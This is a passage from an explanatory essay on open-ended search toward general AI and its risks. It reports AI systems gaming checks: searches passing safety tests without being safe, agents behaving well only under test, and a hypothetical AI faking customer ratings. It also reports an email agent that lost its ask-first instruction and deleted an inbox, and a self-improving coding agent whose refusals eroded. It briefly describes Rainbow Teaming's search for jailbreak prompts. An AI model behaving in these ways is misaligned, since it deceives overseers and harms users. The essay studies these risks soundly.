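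One remedy is to make safety part of the evaluation. Gong and colleagues recommend security checks during selection, so that an agent that breaks the rules cannot become a parent. Zhang and colleagues also suggest a component that agents cannot modify and that can halt the rest. Either would help with faults that people know how to detect. But a search that includes a safety check selects for passing that check, and a long search may find candidates that pass without being safe.

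### Values shaped by competition

Clune bases his concern about values on natural selection, which gave people some of their worst traits because those traits helped their ancestors survive. If simulated agents compete for survival, violence and deception could spread in the same way, perhaps without the researchers realising that their rules encourage them. If harsh competition proved to be the fastest route to general AI, some organisations would have a reason to use it despite the risk.

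*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) explains why values are hard to control in such a search. It distinguishes between what the designer wants, what the search selects for and what the resulting agents pursue. For a network that sorts photographs, the designer wants accuracy and the search selects for it. In an open-ended search for general AI, the selection rule is only a guess about what might lead to intelligence, and the agents may pursue something other than what the rule selects for. Evolution, for example, selected for survival and reproduction, but people have sex for pleasure and use birth control.

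Ecoffet and colleagues see some hope in this, because much of what people value, including justice, love and creativity, goes beyond reproducing as much as possible. An agent produced by harsh competition might likewise come to reject the values that competition favoured. People can also reshape what evolution has produced, as when breeders made foxes tame within 30 generations. But Ecoffet and colleagues also mention that people released cane toads in Australia to control a pest, and the toads damaged the ecosystem without solving the problem. Breeding for good behaviour would also be harder with agents clever enough to behave well only during tests.

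No search has yet produced agents with values rich enough to test these ideas. Recent systems start from language models already trained to refuse harmful requests, so their values do not come from competition alone. Some evidence suggests that self-improvement can weaken the effects of this training. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) studied a coding agent whose weights stayed fixed while it wrote down strategies from its own work on SWE-bench Verified over three rounds. The agent refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests at first, but only 54.4% with its notes in the prompt. The share of harmful requests it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

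This was one agent, and some of the change may have come from filling the prompt with coding advice. But Shao and colleagues also found that models became less safe after training on coding problems the models had set themselves. When the researchers repeated this kind of training and measured safety every ten steps, it declined gradually. None of these experiments involved competition for survival. They suggest that even without it, a search can damage an agent's values by eroding any trait that its score does not reward.

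### Products nobody understands

People usually understand a machine better if they built it from parts they know. A search does not require that understanding, so Clune expects an AI-GA to produce a very large black box. Researchers might eventually work out how it functions, but this could take years, and they would need to understand it most urgently when the system first became powerful.

Ecoffet and colleagues add that many tools for examining neural networks work only on particular architectures. If a search invented a new architecture with its own way of learning, researchers might have to develop new tools before they could examine it. Ecoffet and colleagues propose automating this work, but note that the problem is hard to define precisely enough for a machine to solve.

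The evidence that search produces systems that are harder to understand is mixed. Thompson's evolved circuit was hard to explain, but so was the network that learned to draw a skull by ordinary training. Clune offers the best reply, that hand-designed networks may become so hard to understand that the extra difficulty makes no practical difference. If so, search is no worse than the manual path in this respect, though neither would be safe. Searches that write code have a clearer advantage, at least while the code stays simple enough for people to read.

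### Suffering in simulated populations

Clune argues that a computer simulation of a person, exact down to every particle, would probably feel what the person feels. If so, some artificial agents could suffer, whatever method produced them. A search modelled on evolution might make vast numbers of simulated agents suffer, as vast numbers of animals did before evolution produced human intelligence.

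Even today's searches create huge populations. A full run of the original POET can involve roughly 250 million attempts at an obstacle course, each by a slightly different walker. Those walkers are far too simple to plausibly feel pain. But a search that reached general AI would first produce many agents of intermediate complexity, and whether some of them could feel pain would be a serious question.

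There is no direct evidence that any simulated agent has suffered, and no agreed test for whether one has. Even if machines can feel, suffering may be avoidable. A negative reward is only a number, and an agent might learn from it without feeling anything. A search in which a language model rewrites programs also doesn't need a population of creatures that struggle to survive. Clune asks whether society should ban searches that cause suffering and develop only those that do not. Such a ban would be hard to apply without a way to tell which searches cause suffering.

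### Control and creativity

All these dangers would be easier to manage if designers could steer a search without losing its ability to find new things. Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two imaginary societies that want to invent a particular technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, so they make many discoveries, possibly including new weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists study and what they may tell each other. That society is less likely to publish a dangerous discovery, but also less likely to invent the technology it wants.

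Some researchers who study these dangers make few confident recommendations and propose experiments instead. In one, they would stop an open-ended search partway through, continue it several times with different random choices, and measure how far the results diverge. If the outcomes were similar, designers would have some hope of predicting them. In another, they would use novelty search to find as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. This is difficult because a search normally identifies dangerous candidates by running them.

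Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, argue that unpredictability is part of what makes a system open-ended, because the definition by Hughes and colleagues requires endless novelty. A safety inspection can therefore go out of date. Let $R_t(A)$ be the harm that an observer expects from product $A$, given what the observer knows at time $t$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the highest acceptable level. One inspection is not enough if

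$$R_t(A_{t'}) \leq \varepsilon \quad \text{but} \quad R_t(A_{t^*}) > \varepsilon, \qquad t < t' < t^*$$

A system can produce something that looks acceptable and later produce something that does not. For example, it might invent a series of useful medicines and then a poison.

The definition does not guarantee this, since a product can be surprising and harmless, like an unusual move in Go. It also requires that observers get better at predicting the system as they see more of its products. So the argument is a stronger case for repeated inspection than for the view that nobody can control an open-ended system.

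Sheth and colleagues also describe a three-way tradeoff between safety, speed and novelty, in which improving any two must worsen the third. They do not prove this, and some precautions, such as a sandbox, may have little effect on speed or novelty. Human review is much slower. They cite FunSearch, a program that needed about a million rounds to find a useful new method for packing objects into containers. A person who spent one minute checking each round would need about eight years of full-time work. Sheth and colleagues therefore suggest having automated monitors pass only worrying cases to people, and limiting how much each product may differ from earlier ones, which would directly restrict novelty.

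Their examples of real failures come from systems that are only partly open-ended. In one, an assistant managing a person's email condensed its memory and in the process lost an instruction to ask before acting. It then began deleting the inbox. This is good evidence that long-running agents can lose safety instructions, but it doesn't show how a system that keeps inventing new things would behave.

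### Clune's reasons for continuing

Clune has acknowledged these dangers since 2019 and still works on the technology. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he gives three reasons. Superintelligence could cure diseases, reduce poverty and help protect the environment, and he thinks these benefits outweigh the risks. He also believes humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, so people who care about safety should help build it well. Finally, open-ended search can make AI safer by finding the failures of existing models.

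The last reason has some experimental support. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) uses MAP-Elites to find prompts that make a language model misbehave. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that the prompts are stored in a grid, arranged by features such as the type of risk and the style of attack. The program takes a prompt from one cell and adapts it for another, because a prompt that works for one kind of harm may need only small changes to work for a different one. Developers can use the collection to train the model to resist such prompts. But people choose the grid's categories in advance, so the method can miss kinds of failure nobody has thought of.

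*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) removed that restriction. A scientist model invents tasks and writes code to score them, and a subject model attempts them. The scientist keeps a task only if it is interestingly different from similar tasks in the archive. With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 tasks at about ten cents each. Some exposed surprising failures. For example, GPT-4o could not carry out three simple arithmetic operations in sequence.

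People judged 92.2% of the tasks to be clear and valid, and they mostly agreed with the automatic scoring. Agreement was weaker on the hardest tasks, where developers of more capable models would most need it. Lu and colleagues also note that a model could train on the challenges it invents, so the same method could speed up self-improvement as well as make it safer.

### The premises that critics reject

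Clune and the critics agree that the risks are serious but disagree about whether the benefits outweigh them, whether the technology is inevitable, and whether people can keep control of it.

Conitzer, a computer scientist and game theorist, argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that nobody understands the possible outcomes well enough to call the process safe. He took part in a working group on the conditions under which self-improvement should go ahead. Its suggestions ranged from fixing security flaws in software to preventing AI from taking over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks the answers varied so much because people were imagining different futures, in which AI is a better version of today's software, acts directly in the physical world, or thinks in ways that people cannot follow at all. If he is right, there is little basis for either Clune's judgement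 that the benefits outweigh the risks or a confident prediction of disaster.

Conitzer tests the argument from inevitability with a game. Two companies each decide whether to start a self-improving process. A company that starts gains 1. If one or both start, each company suffers an expected loss of 1.5. The table gives the result for the first company.

| | Second company starts | Second company holds back |
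|---|---|---|
| First company starts | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| First company holds back | −1.5 | 0 |

If the second company is certain to start, the first does better by starting too. But if the second holds back, the first should also hold back, and this is the best outcome for both. The belief that others will go ahead can therefore be partly self-fulfilling. Conitzer compares the companies to neighbours in a shared house that may be extremely flammable, who each light candles because the other does.

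The result depends on the size of the loss. If each process adds a loss of 0.75 to both companies, each company gains by starting one, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither started one. The game leaves out Clune's argument that careful developers might make the process less dangerous. But another well-funded company may also make its rivals less willing to wait, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

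Socher opposes a general slowdown for a different reason. He told Lichtenberg's colleague Jeremy Kahn that a pause would mainly benefit the companies already in the lead, and that other countries would not slow down until they were ahead. The critics think coordination is possible, or at least worth attempting. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press that fully autonomous self-improvement is "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". He is mainly concerned that the process speeds up as AI replaces slower human researchers. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) makes the same criticism of Anthropic, a larger company.

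Socher argues that people at Recursive keep control of the AI by defining its rewards and environments, and that any company would turn off a badly misaligned AI because it would be useless to customers. His own example weakens the first point, because people define the goal and the AI still meets it in ways they did not intend. An AI told to raise a company's customer satisfaction score might create a million bots that give perfect ratings. If told to use only real customers, it might give each of them a $1,000 gift certificate for a perfect rating. Lichtenberg notes that the second point assumes the AI can be turned off. The company would also have to notice the problem, and a fault that customers cannot see may not reduce its sales.

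Clune hopes that safety methods will improve along with the technology, partly through open-ended search. Conitzer welcomes help from AI but objects to leaving all the safety work to it. If people build an AI to do all further work on alignment (the effort to make AI pursue what people want), any mistake they make in building it could pass to every later system. Rainbow Teaming and Automated Capability Discovery do not solve this problem, because people still have to decide which behaviour counts as a failure and check that the automated judge recognises it.

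## The argument that automated search will reach general AI first

Clune expects an AI-GA to reach general AI before the manual path does. The reasons are spread across the 2019 paper, and together they make this argument:

1. In machine learning, learned components have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones.
2. Darwinian evolution produced human intelligence, so a simple process can produce general intelligence.
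3. Methods that can use growing amounts of computing power win in the long run, and AI-GAs can use almost any amount.
4. People have to find fewer ingredients for an AI-GA than for a mind built by hand.
5. The manual path also has to combine its many parts, which may be forbiddingly hard.

Clune holds the conclusion with "high uncertainty" and thinks either path could reach general AI first. Clune also expects the manual path to produce better and more useful systems in the near to middle term, and accepts that it needs less computation. If vastly more computing power became available tomorrow, Clune would be much more confident in AI-GAs. Because the claim is about which path will succeed first, showing that a search would succeed eventually isn't enough to support it.

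### Learned features in hand-designed networks

Computer vision is the clearest example of learned parts replacing hand-made ones. Researchers first tried to program vision entirely by hand, which worked badly. They then designed features, such as detectors for edges and textures, and trained a program to recognise objects from them. From about 2012, networks learned the features as well and did better. Clune finds the same sequence in speech recognition and translation, and expects learned architectures and learning algorithms to replace hand-designed ones too.

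The history is accurate, but people designed the architectures and the learning algorithm of the networks that won in 2012. Training had taken over the design of features, which is work for an inner loop. Clune's prediction is about the outer loop, where each attempt can take a whole training run.

The record for outer loops is shorter and more mixed. DiscoRL, a learning rule found by search, beat every human-designed rule on its main benchmark. Architecture search has done less well. Clune expected it to replace hand design "in the years and decades to come", but seven years later DeepSeek's engineers were still choosing the number and width of their model's layers. His prediction may still come true, since it allowed for decades, but it is a weak reason to expect search to overtake hand design soon.

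### What evolution proves

Clune says that learning as much as possible is the only approach certain to work, because evolution has already done it. Evolution's example is hard to dispute as proof that general intelligence is possible.

But other writers have used the same fact to support engineering. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) discusses arguments by the philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec that if blind evolution could produce intelligence, human engineers should be able to do so within this century. Moravec compared intelligence to flight, which birds, bats and insects achieved long before people did. The comparison suits the manual path fairly well, since engineers designed aircraft directly.

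Evolution's success therefore favours AI-GAs only if people can afford to repeat what evolution did, or enough of it.

### The cost of repeating evolution

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated that cost as part of a long report on when transformative AI might arrive. The report used several "biological anchors", which Epoch AI describes as different answers to the question of how much computation it took to "train" the human brain. The evolution anchor counts all the computation that nervous systems have done since the first neurons:

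$$10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \times 10^{25}\ \text{operations per second} = 10^{41}\ \text{operations}$$

Both inputs are rough. The first is about 300 million years.

For comparison, Our World in Data reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimated training compute of any model in Epoch AI's database, at about $9.4 \times 10^{26}$ operations. Cotra's figure is about 100 trillion times larger. Training runs for notable models have grown about 4.3 times larger each year since 2010, and at that rate a training run would reach $10^{41}$ operations in about 22 years. Growth that fast is unlikely to last so long, because part of it comes from companies spending more on each model.

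Cotra meant the figure as an upper limit, and gave this anchor only 10% of the weight in the final forecast. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, accepts that rerunning evolution would probably produce something as intelligent as people, but doubts the calculation because it includes the animals' neurons and leaves out their environment. A computer would also have to simulate the weather, forests and predators.

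Simulating the neurons could also take far more computation. Shulman and Bostrom assume that about $10^{25}$ neurons are alive at any time, which they get by estimating the number in insects and multiplying it by ten to cover other animals. With the most detailed neuron models, a computer that repeated a billion years of evolution in one year would need about $10^{44}$ operations per second. Over the year, that is some 30 billion times Cotra's total.

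However, a search could skip most of what nature did. Computers run on electricity, so programmers do not have to reinvent the chemistry of cells. Much of evolution involved contests that had little to do with intelligence, such as the one between parasites and immune systems. Evolution also often selected against larger brains, which use more energy and take longer to mature, and it kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. An engineer could select for intelligence directly, using a smooth series of tests in a simple, abstract world.

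Shulman and Bostrom could not estimate how much all this would save. They write that it might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The table applies those savings to Cotra's figure.

| Saving | Operations needed | Compared with GPT-6 Astra | Years of growth at 4.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10^{41}$ | 100 trillion times as many | 22 |
| 5 orders of magnitude | $10^{36}$ | 1 billion times as many | 14 |
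| 10 orders of magnitude | $10^{31}$ | 10,000 times as many | 6 |
| 25 orders of magnitude | $10^{16}$ | a tiny fraction | 0 |

Nobody has found savings as large as those in the last row. The search that produced DiscoRL used far more than $10^{16}$ operations and yielded only a learning rule for games. The other rows are compatible with what researchers know. Clune predicts that a better understanding of what environments did for evolution will reduce the computation needed by orders of magnitude, but he does not give a number. POET and novelty search are attempts to find such savings, but researchers have so far measured the savings only on obstacle courses and mazes, and those results are little help in estimating how much computation it would take to produce a mind.

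### Why every observer finds that evolution succeeded

All these estimates assume that one planet's worth of evolution is enough to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the human case cannot establish this. Intelligence might evolve on most planets with life, or it might take extraordinary luck and evolve on only one such planet in $10^{1000}$. Either way, every civilisation will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, because there are no observers on the planets where it didn't (an observation selection effect).

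How much the effect matters depends on how people should treat their own existence as evidence, which philosophers have not settled. Suppose a million planets have life. On one theory, half of them produce a civilisation, and on another, only one does. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, people should count their own existence as evidence for theories on which more observers exist, which favours the first theory by 500,000 to 1. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were chosen at random from the observers who actually exist. On both theories, all of those observers live on planets that produced a civilisation, so finding oneself on such a planet favours neither.

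Shulman and Bostrom note that the Self-Indication Assumption makes intelligence look easy to evolve almost regardless of the biological evidence, which some people may find objectionable. Without that assumption, the case must rest on evidence that the selection effect does not distort. One kind is convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at the same trait. Octopuses, for instance, became clever independently of mammals, and people would exist to ask the question even if octopuses had not. Such evidence rules out many, but not all, of the ways intelligence might have been exceedingly hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that evolution should still make people more confident that human-level AI is feasible.

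An AI-GA's chances also depend on which step in evolution was improbable. If it was an early one, such as the origin of complex cells, a software search avoids it. If it was the step from clever animals to people, a search might have to repeat that stage an enormous number of times, and the savings in the table would not help much.

### The bitter lesson

Clune takes the premise about computing power from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that the biggest lesson of 70 years of AI research is that general methods using computation outperform other methods by a large margin. Computation keeps getting cheaper, but researchers tend to work as if the amount available were fixed. They build their own knowledge into a system, which helps for the length of a typical project. Then much more computing power becomes available, and a simpler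 method works better. Sutton recalls that the chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game.

However, people designed that program. It searched through chess moves, and no outer loop searched through designs. The lesson is a good reason not to fill a system with hand-coded knowledge, but language models are consistent with it too, since they use one general method that improves with more computation. Growing computing power gives both AI-GAs and language models an advantage over a mind assembled from dozens of specialised modules, but it does not favour AI-GAs over language models, and a search needs extra computation to train many candidates to find one.

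Recent figures from Anthropic raise a different doubt, about whether computing power matters as much as Sutton thought. In December 2026 Kaplan published data on how the company's models had improved over time. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models released that year used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations in training, including some that set new performance records. That is less than a ninth of the estimated total for GPT-6 Astra. Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) explains that the figure includes reinforcement learning, but a commenter there adds that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

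Kaplan also gives examples of progress that did not come from better text prediction. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training. They scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, and Kaplan attributes such gains to the reinforcement learning that followed. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. The comparisons are imperfect because the two companies measure prediction on different data and the capability scores come from different test settings.

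If better algorithms matter more than bigger training runs, that seems to count against the bitter lesson. But finding a better algorithm takes computation too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes software progress as the result of thinking of ideas and running experiments to see which ones work, and uses this model:

$$\text{progress} \propto (\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{experiment compute})^{0.45}$$

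In this model, ten times as much research labour, whether human or AI, makes progress only about 3.5 times as fast if the computing power for experiments stays the same. With ten times as much of both, progress is ten times as fast. The exponents are assumptions, but it is plausible that extra labour helps less when computing power is fixed, because ideas are of little use if they can't be tested.

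These experiments are the outer loop of AI research. A model that took only $10^{26}$ operations to train may have depended on thousands of earlier runs used to work out how to train it. So Kaplan's figures do not show that computing power has stopped mattering, because some of it may have moved from the final training run to the experiments before it. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, also credits algorithms for many recent gains but still calls computing power an important foundation of AI research.

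Algorithms and computing power are also hard to separate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithmic improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In an invented example, the same change multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. Sutton's lesson still holds despite these findings if it covers all the computation behind a system, including the experiments. Whether that helps the case for AI-GAs depends on whether the experiments are chosen by people or by an automatic rule.

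### Language models as counterevidence

Large language models have become far more general than any AI system of 2019, with only a few hand-designed parts. A typical one uses about eight of the more than fifty building blocks that Clune listed that year:

- attention, which lets the network draw on the relevant earlier text
- shortcuts between layers
- normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range
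- activation functions, which determine how strongly each unit responds
- well-chosen starting weights
- an optimizer such as Adam
- a schedule for the learning rate
- learning from unlabelled data

The ambitious projects that Clune cited in 2019 already combined about six to thirteen blocks, so the number of parts hardly grew while the results improved greatly. The list also includes planning, causal reasoning and theory of mind (understanding what others think). Nobody built modules for these into language models, so any such abilities the models have came from training. This is good evidence for Clune's first premise, that learning replaces hand design, but it weakens the fourth and fifth, because the manual path turned out to need fewer parts than Clune feared.

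Combining the parts also turned out to be manageable. Gradient descent adjusts all the layers together, so no engineer has to fit a planning module to a language module. Clune had worried that the work would require something like the Apollo programme, while researchers were used to small teams that published a few papers a year. The leading AI companies have since reorganised around a few very large models. Automated search faces the same difficulty, because parts that work badly together lower a candidate's score, and the search has to train the candidate to measure this.

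The short list of parts leaves out the most important ingredient, human writing. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured how much the choice of text has contributed to progress. They took a public recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of text from each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on different combinations. The newer collections made training 12.0 times as efficient, and the newer recipes only 3.7 times. The collections had improved because people gathered more of the web and got better at extracting and filtering it. These models used at most $10^{19}$ operations, and if Davidson is right about scale, the recipes may matter more in large models.

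Some apparent algorithmic progress may therefore be better use of human writing. An AI-GA that started from scratch would have to produce its own equivalent of that writing, which is why the amount of computation evolution needs matters much more to Clune's argument than to a company that trains language models.

### Whether the prediction can fail

Clune considers the possibility that the manual path might need only a few parts, by analogy with unified theories in physics, but replies that an AI-GA is itself the search for a few simple building blocks that can produce general AI, so "true unification would validate it". Taken literally, this reply means that no result could count against the argument. If general AI needs hundreds of parts, the manual path is too hard, and if it needs only a few, the AI-GA view is confirmed.

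The reply conflates two claims, that the recipe for general AI is simple and that an automated search, not a group of people, will find the system. Physics shows that the first can be true without the second, because its unified theories were simple and physicists worked them out themselves. Language models are evidence that the recipe is simple, at least if the training text doesn't count as part of it, but they are little evidence for the claim about search, since people found the recipe.

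Clune's prediction can be tested against the three pillars, because the developers of the first general AI should have records of who or what chose each one. The prediction succeeded if an automated process chose all three, and failed if people did, even if the recipe was short. A mixed result seems more likely than either, and judging the prediction would then require a rule, agreed in advance, for how much automation is enough.

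### A hybrid for now

On present evidence, Clune's premises make a good case for learning as much of an AI system as possible instead of designing it by hand, but a weaker case that automated search will reach general AI first. We know from evolution that a search can work, but not how much computation it would take. Computing power still matters, but it has helped people who train language models at least as much as people who run searches. The two premises about the difficulty of building by hand are now much less convincing. Learned parts keep replacing hand-made ones, but mostly within designs that people chose.

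Clune foresaw that researchers would mix the paths and that it would often be hard to tell which one a project belonged to. "Hybrid" describes today's leading systems better than either pure type does. People choose most of the architecture, the goals and the training text, training produces the abilities, and AI systems run a growing share of the experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the extent to which AI is building its own next version, which treats the mixture as a matter of degree.

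Outsiders still disagree about how far along that scale the company is. METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, arguing that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments, and that the extra computing power accounts for part of the acceleration. On either estimate, the automated part of the work started from models that people had designed and trained on human writing. A search from scratch would have to overtake systems with that head start, and if it used the internet to catch up, as Clune suggested in 2019, it would become a hybrid too.
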